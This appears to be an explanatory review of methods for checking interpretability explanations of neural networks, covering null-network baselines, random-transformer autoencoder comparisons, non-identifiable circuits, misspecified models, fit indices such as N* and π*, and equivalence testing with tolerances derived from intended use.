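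Another test resembles CHIVE. The prompt gives Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If Qwen answers wrongly, the explanation should help a judge decide whether the mark caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the training method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the network would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's results on a similar task suggest a different problem there. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

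On two other tests, scores fell after the first 100 steps even though reconstruction kept improving. One was about the period of a book, and the other checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method for a math problem that the network had just solved without writing out any reasoning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly reports that better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily give better reconstruction of behavior.

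Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims directly, by using a language model to reward accurate claims and penalize inaccurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims mainly because they became vague, which also made them harder to refute. For example, "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago" became "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

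## Comparing the fit with random networks and rival explanations

Passing a check supports an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed it. Even with properly held-out data, a check can fail to meet this condition. The method may be so flexible that it fits a network without the mechanism equally well, or a rival explanation may pass the same check.

### A test against null networks

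A null network is one in which the claimed mechanism is absent, for instance because somebody has replaced its weights with random numbers. In *The Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues use such networks as the reference for a test:

1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and compute it for the target network.
2. Build B null networks.
3. Run the whole method on each of them, including any training or search, and record the score.
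4. Report

p = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

In an invented example, a sentiment probe classifies 84 percent of sentences correctly, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. It does only slightly better than new probes trained on 99 null networks, which average 80 percent. Seven of those reach at least 84 percent, so p = (1 + 7)/(99 + 1) = 0.08.

The p-value has the same formula as in a predictive check, but here a small value is evidence for the explanation rather than against it. This is because the reference values come from networks without the mechanism instead of from the explanation model.

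If the target network were another draw from the null distribution, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, where B is the number of null networks. The test is therefore calibrated for any B, but the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. Someone who tests all 12 layers of a network at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 null networks.

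A small p-value still doesn't show that the explanation is right. Training changes a network in many ways, including the sizes of its weights, and any of these changes might make a wrong explanation fit the trained network better than random ones. It helps to choose a null that differs from the target network as little as possible apart from the mechanism. Some nulls keep part of the trained network, such as the embeddings, which are the learned vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer.

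| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the fit depend on training at all? |
| All weights random except the embeddings | Does it depend on anything learned after the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Partly trained network | Was the fit already this good earlier in training? |
| Activations of one layer randomly rotated | Does it depend on these particular neurons? |
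| Labels shuffled | Could the method fit arbitrary labels this well? |
| New random vector each time a token occurs | Does it depend on which words are in the text? |

A null can also be useless for a particular method, as rotating the activations is for a linear probe. If R is a rotation, a probe with weights Rw gives the same output on the rotated activation Rh as a probe with weights w gives on h, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Probes can therefore reach exactly the same accuracy on rotated activations, and p is 1 whatever the network has learned. Rotation is a sensible null for the claim that one neuron responds to striped animals, and it takes little compute because the researcher can reuse recorded activations.

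### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 nulls each. The first two experiments compared BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once, with copies whose weights were all random.

For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on every layer. The probes all did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those trained on the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. This is probably because a random network still gives the word "dreadful" a fairly consistent activation wherever it appears. The average over a sentence then reflects which words it contains, and the probe can learn from the labels which words are negative.

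For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, they trained probes on individual tokens from 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

The third experiment repeated a well-known result about place names, in which a linear probe predicts latitude and longitude from a language model's activations. The nulls kept the embeddings of the trained model, Pythia-160m, and randomized the layers after them. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the nulls. The trained layers therefore contribute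 to the "map", but much of it was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also a product of training, and this experiment doesn't show how much of their 0.45 is learned.

BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, since the probes could read it from them. The probes could also read it from the random copies, because random layers don't necessarily destroy information. If a random layer multiplies h by an invertible matrix M, a probe on Mh can undo the multiplication and recover anything that a probe on h could. Failing to beat the null therefore means that the experiment found no sign that training made sentiment easier to read. The useful quantity is the trained network's gain over the null, and a test with 1,000 sentences could miss a small gain.

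Méloux and colleagues suggest adding a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the tokens themselves. Checking whether a string of brackets is balanced would probably qualify, since the answer depends on the order of the brackets as well as their number.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the normal model and on four altered versions:

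- one with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

A language model then wrote labels for 100 features per autoencoder. To score each label, it judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. The random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which was near chance. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while in the smallest, the random versions did noticeably worse. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random versions.

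The autoencoder model h = b + Wz + ε suggests why. If a random layer multiplies h by a matrix M, the result is

Mh = Mb + (MW)z + Mε

This has the same form, with the same sparse code z and a new dictionary MW. If the words going into the network already have a sparse structure, a random network can pass it on. The autoencoder may then describe the random network's activations quite accurately, so a good label doesn't show that the network *learned* the concept. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

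They did find a statistic that differs between trained and random models. For each feature, let q_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, counted over the texts that activate it most. The entropy

H = −Σ q_t log q_t

is zero if the feature responds to a single token, and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it was usually lower, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, however, because the control had high entropy everywhere.

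Other results are more favorable to the usual scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They tested only one family of models and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing beyond what random networks contain. Whether a score can distinguish trained from random networks seems to depend on the network and the data, so researchers have to make the comparison for each case they study.

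### Alignment maps that fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that even under interventions, a random network can respond as an algorithm predicts, depending on how the researcher is allowed to look for the algorithm's variables. Interchange interventions on language models usually swap coordinates produced by an invertible matrix. The definition of causal abstraction also allows a nonlinear invertible map φ, whose inverse φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an ordinary activation.

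Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof needs some further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs give different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables

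Roughly, φ can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces a different activation, φ can identify the input and write the algorithm's variables into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can send the new combination to whichever activation produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. For language models, they used the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible neural network as φ, accuracy on held-out swaps was essentially perfect in untrained Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, none of which can do the task. With a linear φ, accuracy was close to perfect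 only in the fully trained model.

A second task presents two pairs of vectors and asks whether the vectors are equal within both pairs or within neither. The flexible maps reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks for one algorithm, but for another, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a map that was too small.

Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. One defense of this claim is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. Sutter and colleagues reply that networks appear to encode some concepts nonlinearly, and that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They concede that the theorem's map is extremely overfitted, so it might fail on unfamiliar inputs. But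 their learned maps had already passed on held-out swaps, so a test would need inputs that differ more from the training data.

As a partial check, a researcher can train the same kind of map on untrained networks and report how much higher the accuracy is on the trained one. In the indirect-object experiments, this gain is large for linear maps and almost zero for the most flexible ones. The linear alignment is therefore some evidence about what the model learned, but the flexible alignment isn't, even if the model does encode name order nonlinearly.

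### Two pathways to one output

Null networks don't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task as a choice of queries, admissible explanations and error measure. They call a task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that the researcher has declared unimportant. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, more data doesn't make the task identifiable, because they would still tie if the researcher knew every risk exactly.

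The example is again the toy network in which A and B copy the input X, which is 1 with probability p, and the output is Y = A or B. The candidate circuits are ∅ (no internal nodes), {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and nodes outside the circuit are always 0. A circuit's prediction takes into account any values that a query sets for nodes inside the circuit and ignores any that it sets for nodes outside. The table gives the probability that each circuit predicts the wrong output.

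| Query | Network's output | ∅ | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | p | p | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | p | 0 | p | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still produces a tie between {A} and {B}, which have one node each. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike could choose between them. The preference for small circuits also does harm here, because it discards {A, B}, the only circuit that gets every row right once interventions are included.

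The interventions break the tie. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X through B, but {A} predicts 0 and is wrong whenever X is 1. When A is set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but {B} still predicts X and is wrong whenever X is 0. If all five queries are equally likely, {A} and {B} each have a risk of (p + 1 − p)/5, or 20 percent, whatever p is. The risk of {A, B} is zero. Two runs with X = 1 would be enough to rule out {A} and {B}, because setting A to 0 refutes the first and setting B to 0 refutes the second.

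In general, adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every query perfectly. But a researcher has to know which queries to add. Here there are two nodes to try, while in a large network a backup pathway may be active only on certain inputs, and it can be hard to find an intervention that exposes it.

### How many explanations fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly. There were on average 536 ways per circuit to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

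They also started from algorithms and looked for where the network might carry them out. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both aligned perfectly with the same network under interchange interventions. Together they had 159 perfect alignments.

The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

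These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In one listed circuit, two of the explanations differ only in the gate for the output neuron. If P and Q are the neurons that feed it, the gate is "not P" in one explanation and "Q and not P" in the other. The two gates give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which no input causes. An intervention could distinguish the two explanations, but they give the same account of how the network normally works. The two XOR algorithms differ more, because they have different intermediate quantities.

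### Realists and pragmatists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a correct explanation to find. On their view, a trained network that generalizes contains an idealized explanation of its own behavior, made up of its learned representations and the computations on them. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate values match the network's at every layer, which is stricter than matching outputs. In the two-pathway network, {A} fails this standard without any intervention, because {A} assigns B the value 0, but B actually equals X. The standard doesn't distinguish "not P" from "Q and not P", because their values agree on every input.

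They argue that a successful explanation is approximately true by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and these behave like real representations under intervention, then it probably resembles what the network does. Sutter and colleagues' untrained models are a problem for this argument. The algorithm predicted the effects of interventions almost perfectly in networks that couldn't do the task, and the flexibility of the map explains that success even if the algorithm doesn't resemble what the networks do. The argument is more convincing after a comparison with null networks, and when rival explanations succeed equally well, it can support only what they have in common.

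Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation also depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a crude intervention. In *The Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues add that realists need identifiability as much as anyone, because realists can't claim to have found the true algorithm if several fit the evidence.

A pragmatist can accept several explanations of the same network, asking only that each help people predict and control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option in their study of small networks, and point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. For researchers who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component that an explanation leaves out. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole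 set of explanations that fit, for example "either pathway suffices", instead of picking one arbitrarily.

The pragmatic view seems reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions for everything users will do with them. {A} is good enough for someone who only wants to predict the output from A's activation. But someone who trusts {A} and wants to switch the behavior off will set A to 0, and the output will still follow X through B. The queries therefore have to include the intended uses before anyone treats rival explanations as interchangeable.

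## Judging the size of a discrepancy

Every explanation simplifies, so no explanation model is exactly true. A network can supply enough data for a sensitive check to reject any such model, however small the discrepancy.

Suppose an explanation model predicts that a circuit's rule gives the network's output on 90 percent of inputs, and the true figure is 89 percent. In n independent observations, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1/n), or 0.3/√n. A two-sided 5 percent test rejects if the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.90. If the true rate is exactly that far away, the observed rate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, so the test rejects half of the time. This happens when

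1.96 × 0.3/√n = 0.01, or n ≈ 3,460

With a million observations, the test rejects half of the time when the true rate is 90.06 percent. If tokens are correlated, reaching this point takes more data, but the effective sample size still grows as the researcher adds documents.

In 1938, the statistician Joseph Berkson wrote that he was sure any real measurements would fail a test for the bell curve if there were around 200,000 of them. He argued that if the result of a large test is known in advance, there is no use in running a small one. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes him and gives an example with far fewer observations. The blood pressures of 1,239 women follow a bell curve closely except in the tails, yet a standard test rejects the bell curve with a p-value of 0.0016. In another dataset, the heights of 2,603 women pass the same test when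 recorded to a tenth of a centimeter but fail it badly when rounded to whole centimeters. Networks often store activations in coarse 16-bit formats, so replicates need the same rounding as the real data.

### What the parameters of a false model mean

Statisticians call a family of models misspecified if none of its members equals the process that produced the data. Fitting such a family still gives an answer, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out what that answer estimates. Let g be the true distribution and f_θ the model with parameters θ. As the lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (Stanford, 2016) explain, the average log-likelihood of a large sample approaches

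E_g[log f_θ(Y)] = E_g[log g(Y)] − KL(g ‖ f_θ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes the KL divergence. If a single member of the family is closest to the truth by this measure, the fit converges to it.

Suppose a model gives every contract the same rate of feature activity, but the real rate is 90 percent in leases and 30 percent in employment contracts. If the sample contains equal numbers of tokens from each, the fitted rate converges to 60 percent, which is wrong for every contract. If two thirds of the tokens come from leases, it converges to 70 percent, although the network is the same. The fitted rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network.

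Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that when the true relationship is curved, the slope of the best-fitting line also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the network's output is exactly x², where x is the strength of some feature, and the explanation models it as a straight line in x. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and a typical error of only 0.07. If x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3. A researcher who fitted the line on the lower range and then steered the network to x = 2 would expect an output of 1.8 and get 4.

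A false model also makes estimates vary between samples even when there is no noise. In this example the output is an exact function of x, but the slope fitted to 100 random inputs has a standard deviation of 0.032 across samples, because each sample covers the curve a little differently. The usual standard error formula gives only 0.026. Buja and colleagues recommend resampling whole observations, inputs together with outputs, which gives correct standard errors in large samples even when the model is wrong. In their regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones, and the effect of industrial buildings, which had looked strong, became unconvincing. A researcher studying activations would resample whole documents.

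Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. This suggests testing an explanation's parameters by refitting them on different kinds of text and seeing whether they change. If the activity rate is 90 percent on leases and 30 percent on employment contracts, the researcher should report both.

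The divergence that remains at the closest member is an example of what Méloux and colleagues call residual risk. They distinguish it from estimation error, which more data can reduce because it comes from limited data or the choice of random seed. They also suggest that researchers could estimate the residual risk of all linear explanations to study whether networks represent concepts as linear directions. In practice, a researcher only knows the risk of the best explanation found so far, so a high value could also mean that the search was poor. In the example with equal numbers of leases and employment contracts, the residual risk is about 0.2 per token when KL divergence is the error measure and each kind of contract is scored separately, and no single rate can reduce it. It is hard to know whether 0.2 is a lot. Lindsay and Liu make this complaint about statistical distances in general,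 and the measures below express the discrepancy in units that are easier to judge.

### The sample size that exposes the model

Lindsay and Liu propose using the sample size at which the model's failure becomes noticeable. Their model credibility index, N*, is the number of observations at which a 5 percent test rejects the model half of the time. It is infinite for a true model and finite for a false one, as long as the test can detect the fault at all. For data that fall into categories, they derive two approximations:

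N* ≈ c / (2 · KL(g ‖ f))  and  N* ≈ δ² / Σ (g_t − f_t)²/f_t

Here g_t and f_t are the true and predicted probabilities of category t, f is the best-fitting member of the family, c is the test's critical value, and δ² is a constant that depends on the degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, c and δ² are both about 3.84. For a predicted rate of 90 percent and a true rate of 89 percent, the two formulas give about 3,560 and 3,460. Both values vary inversely with a squared distance, so a model half as far from the truth has an N* four times as large.

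The bracket model from earlier predicted that the network misses 2.3 percent of due brackets, and the network missed 2.9 percent. If 2.9 percent is the true rate, N* is about 2,400 brackets, so somebody who sees a few hundred would probably not notice the difference. The sentiment probe's error model predicted 10 percent errors on sentences with a negation, but the real rate was 30 percent, so N* is roughly ten negated sentences.

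N* depends on the test as well as the model. For the blood pressure data, three common tests give 315, 240 and 220. If the true distribution is logistic and the model is Gaussian, N* is about 485 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test is more sensitive near the center than in the tails, which are heavier in the logistic distribution. A test that is sensitive to the tails, such as the Anderson–Darling test, is better for studying extreme activations. N* rises from 485 to about 2,650 if the data are compared with a replicate of the same size rather than the model's exact distribution, because the replicate adds sampling noise. Values of N* are therefore only comparable if they come from the same kind of test.

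To estimate N*, Lindsay and Liu draw many subsets of size m from the data without replacement, test each subset, and look for the m at which half of the tests reject. They warn that the estimate is unreliable unless the full dataset is more than about ten times as large as m. A researcher studying a network can usually draw fresh inputs for every test, and so needs subsets only when labels are scarce.

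### The share of cases to set aside

Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994), in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods*, measure how much of the population the model has to exclude. They write the true distribution P as a mixture

P = (1 − π)Φ + πΨ

where Φ belongs to the model and Ψ can be anything. Their index π* is the smallest π for which this is possible. A π* of 0.1 means that the model could be exactly right about 90 percent of the population, with no restriction on the other 10 percent.

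Both papers analyze the same two tables, one of eye color against hair color and one of number of children against income. Under the model for each table, the row and column variables are independent.

| | Eye and hair color | Children and income |
|---|---|---|
| People | 592 | 25,263 |
| Chi-squared statistic | 138 | 569 |
| N* | 32 | 425 |
| π* | 29.8% | 10.4% |

The chi-squared test rejects independence in both tables, and its statistic is larger for children and income because that sample is much larger. By both N* and π*, children and income are much closer to independence. Rudas and colleagues add that whether 10.4 percent is small enough depends partly on the purpose of the analysis.

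An explanation with a π* of 10 percent might sound like one that works on nine inputs out of ten, but this can be misleading for rare features. Take the earlier example of two features that share a topic. Each is active on 3,125 tokens per million, and both are active on 195, where independence predicts about 10. For a two-by-two table with counts a (neither active), b and c (only one active) and d (both active), Rudas and colleagues show that

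π* = (ad − bc) / (an)

when the features are positively related and a is larger than d, with n as the total. This gives 186 tokens per million, or 0.02 percent. By this measure independence is nearly perfect, yet the excluded tokens make up 96 percent of those on which both features are active. A researcher who wants to know what happens when the two features meet would be excluding almost all the relevant data. N* is more sensitive here. A sample of about 3,550 tokens has an even chance of containing at least one token with both features active, and a single one is already surprising under independence, with a probability of about 3 percent.

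A different problem is that empty cells can inflate the estimate of π*. Suppose the two features are independent and the researcher looks at only 100,000 tokens. More than a third of such samples contain no token with both features active. An independent table can have an empty cell there only if one feature never fires, so the estimate excludes every token on which the rarer feature fires, about 0.3 percent of the sample, although the true π* is zero. *Factors Influencing The Mixture Index of Model Fit in Contingency Tables* compares several ways to deal with empty cells.

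*The mixture index of fit and minimax regression* (1999) extends the index to continuous data, such as activations. If p is the true density and f is the model's, 1 − π* is the largest share s for which s·f(x) never exceeds p(x). If the model gives any probability to values that never occur, s must be zero. The Gaussian model of a ReLU neuron's output allows negative values, so its π* is 100 percent however well it fits elsewhere. The index therefore penalizes impossible predictions heavily but rare events that the model misses only lightly.

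### Testing whether the model is close enough

A test can also directly assess whether the discrepancy is small enough to accept. In 1954 Hodges and Lehmann proposed distinguishing statistical from practical significance by replacing the exact null hypothesis with a zone of distributions close enough to it. This zone has many names in different fields, and *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* lists "equivalence margin" and "good-enough belt" among them. Its half-width is the tolerance, the largest discrepancy acceptable for the explanation's intended use.

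Unlike Shi and colleagues' equivalence test for circuits, an equivalence test in the stricter sense starts from the assumption that the discrepancy is too large, and the data have to show otherwise. Let D̂ be the estimated discrepancy, SE its standard error and δ the tolerance. The explanation passes at the 5 percent level if the whole interval

D̂ ± 1.645 · SE

lies between −δ and δ. If the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, the explanation is clearly not good enough, and if it crosses a boundary, the researcher needs more data. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a Bayesian rule with the same three outcomes.

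More data makes this test more likely to accept a good explanation. Suppose again that the predicted rate is 90 percent and the true rate is 89 percent, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. With 10,600 independent observations, the equivalence test accepts the explanation 95 percent of the time, while the ordinary test rejects it 92 percent of the time. Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues (2019), in *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework*, found a similar contrast in simulated regressions without a real effect. As the sample grew from 20 to 100, p-values hardly changed, but the share of the posterior within the tolerance depended strongly on the sample size.

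*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a tolerance to check models of how players reason about an opponent. Humans and language models played 150 rounds of a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. For each group of players, Sohail and colleagues fitted several cognitive models, drew 2,000 artificial datasets from the best one, and subtracted the real average of each statistic from its average in each artificial dataset. They accepted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5 percent of these differences lay within 0.05 of zero, rejected it if fewer than 2.5 percent did, and otherwise left it undecided. The table shows how often players switched between working and shirking.

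| Players | Real switching rate | Simulated rate (95% interval) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.455 | 0.479 (0.47–0.49) | yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.531 | 0.426 (0.42–0.44) | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.044 | 0.091 (0.07–0.11) | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.004 | 0.066 (0.05–0.08) | no |

An ordinary predictive check would reject the model of the human players, because the real rate lies outside the interval. Sohail and colleagues accept it because the difference is only about 0.024, and that tolerance seems reasonable for a rate near one half. It is much too generous for DeepSeek, which almost never switched. The model fitted to DeepSeek failed the check, but a simulated rate of 0.03 with a similar spread would have passed, even though it is more than seven times the real rate. The tolerance for rare events should probably be a ratio. Sohail and colleagues also simulated the same players they had fitted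 the model to and treated the real average as exact, so acceptance doesn't show that the model would predict new players equally well.

### Deriving a tolerance from use

Sohail and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05 for every statistic, which is convenient but unrelated to how anyone will use the model. A better method is to name a decision that depends on the explanation and work out how wrong the prediction could be before the decision should change. The researcher should do this before seeing the discrepancy, since almost any result can look tolerable afterwards.

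For a general description, average error is often enough to judge a discrepancy. Someone writing that a network closes "about 97 or 98 percent" of due brackets can tolerate an error of a percentage point, so the bracket model's error of 0.6 points is acceptable. If a company uses the same prediction to plan for a coding tool that closes ten million brackets a day, 0.6 points means 60,000 unexpected errors a day, which may be too many.

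Safety claims are usually about rare failures, which an average can hide. Suppose an operator uses a probe to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and the explanation of the probe predicts that it misses 1 percent of them. The chatbot receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and the operator can accept one miss a week. That is one in 70 harmful requests, or 1.4 percent, so the actual miss rate can exceed the prediction by at most 0.4 percentage points. This tolerance applies only to harmful requests, because a probe that missed all of them could still be right on 99.999 percent of all requests.

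This tolerance also determines how much data the test needs. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, showing reliably that it is below 1.4 percent requires about 7,000 independent harmful requests, which would take nearly two years to arrive. The researcher could write or generate requests instead, but the estimate would then describe the probe's performance on artificial requests. If the tolerance is one failure per million inputs, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is within it requires about three million representative inputs, even if the test finds no failures.

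Different uses can also require different discrepancy statistics. Méloux and colleagues match description to queries about the network's ordinary behavior, prediction to queries about new kinds of input, and control to queries about interventions. Someone who plans to steer the network therefore needs a tolerance for the error in the predicted effect of steering, even if the error on ordinary text is small. If nobody can name a use, reporting the discrepancy with its interval is better than inventing a threshold, since readers can then apply their own.

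### Keeping an explanation known to be false

An explanation can fail every reasonable tolerance and still be the best one available. The forum post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* argues for keeping such explanations. Its example is whether future AI systems will run explicit search internally or do something weirder and more complicated. The post treats "something weirder" as always the more likely answer. But that answer covers so many possibilities that it predicts almost nothing, whereas a specific model makes concrete predictions that may be accurate even if the model is literally false.

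We can test this argument on the bracket model, which failed its check because the network missed 116 of 4,000 brackets. The model gives exactly 116 misses a probability of about 0.0019. A rival model that treats all miss rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives every count from 0 to 4,000 the same probability, about 0.00025. The rejected model therefore gave the result nearly eight times the probability that the vague rival did, even though the rival would almost never fail a check. But a rival that treats all rates below 10 percent as equally likely, and rules out higher ones, gives 116 misses a probability of about 0.0025, slightly higher than the bracket model does. So a specific prediction has an advantage only if it is close enough to the result, and the comparison should include moderately vague rivals.

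The post also recommends building several independent models and trusting a prediction more if they agree on it. This works only if the models really are independent. Two of the autoencoder models compared earlier gave matching predictions of how often two given features would be active together. One had independent features, and the other had exactly 50 random features per token. Both predictions would be wrong by a factor of about 20 for features that share a topic. They matched because both models were built on the false assumption that features are unrelated to one another.

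A commenter on the post objected that in some fields many plausible models make very different predictions, most of them false. The commenter accepted the argument for trained agents, because training forces them to accomplish the objective, which limits how they can behave whatever happens inside. The same reasoning suggests caution when an explanation of a network predicts the right output on inputs like the training data. Many false explanations will do the same, because the network was trained to produce that output. On unusual inputs or under interventions, the output depends more on the details of the mechanism, so a false explanation is more likely to predict it incorrectly.

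*All Models Are False* argues more generally that deliberate simplification is necessary for learning about the world, and that false models can still solve problems correctly. Buja and colleagues likewise accept that an analyst may keep a misspecified model because it is easy to interpret. In both cases, the model has to be accurate for the purpose it serves. The straight line fitted to x² summarizes the curve well between 0 and 1, and anyone who keeps it should record that range with the slope.

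## Finding which assumption a failed check refutes

A failed check shows that some part of the explanation model is wrong, but not whether that part is the explanation itself or an auxiliary assumption.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. F. E. Neumann had claimed that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. Otto Wiener used this claim to predict a pattern of light and dark bands, but didn't find them in his experiment. His prediction also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with Wiener's result if intensity depends on potential energy instead. Duhem concluded that an experiment can test only a whole group of hypotheses, and that a failure doesn't show which of them to change. W. V. O. Quine later extended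 this conclusion to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Newton's theory failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When the theory also failed to predict Mercury's orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

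This doesn't mean that researchers can save any explanation they like. Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's position doesn't imply it, although several philosophers have read him that way. Researchers can also often test an auxiliary assumption separately. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking them apart, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel. Interpretability researchers are closer to the watchmaker. They need auxiliary assumptions to derive numerical predictions from an explanation such as "active on legal contracts", but they can measure how strongly neighboring tokens are correlated without knowing what the feature represents.

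### Learning from a failure

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, check a model to learn how it fails, so they choose statistics sensitive to errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. They modeled how income affects voting in the American states, and their first model gave each state its own baseline but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong, because the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They then gave each state its own income effect.

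The pattern in the errors mattered as well as their size. Statistical models usually represent errors as noise without a pattern, but these errors varied with the wealth of the state. The sentiment probe's errors on negated sentences were informative for the same reason.

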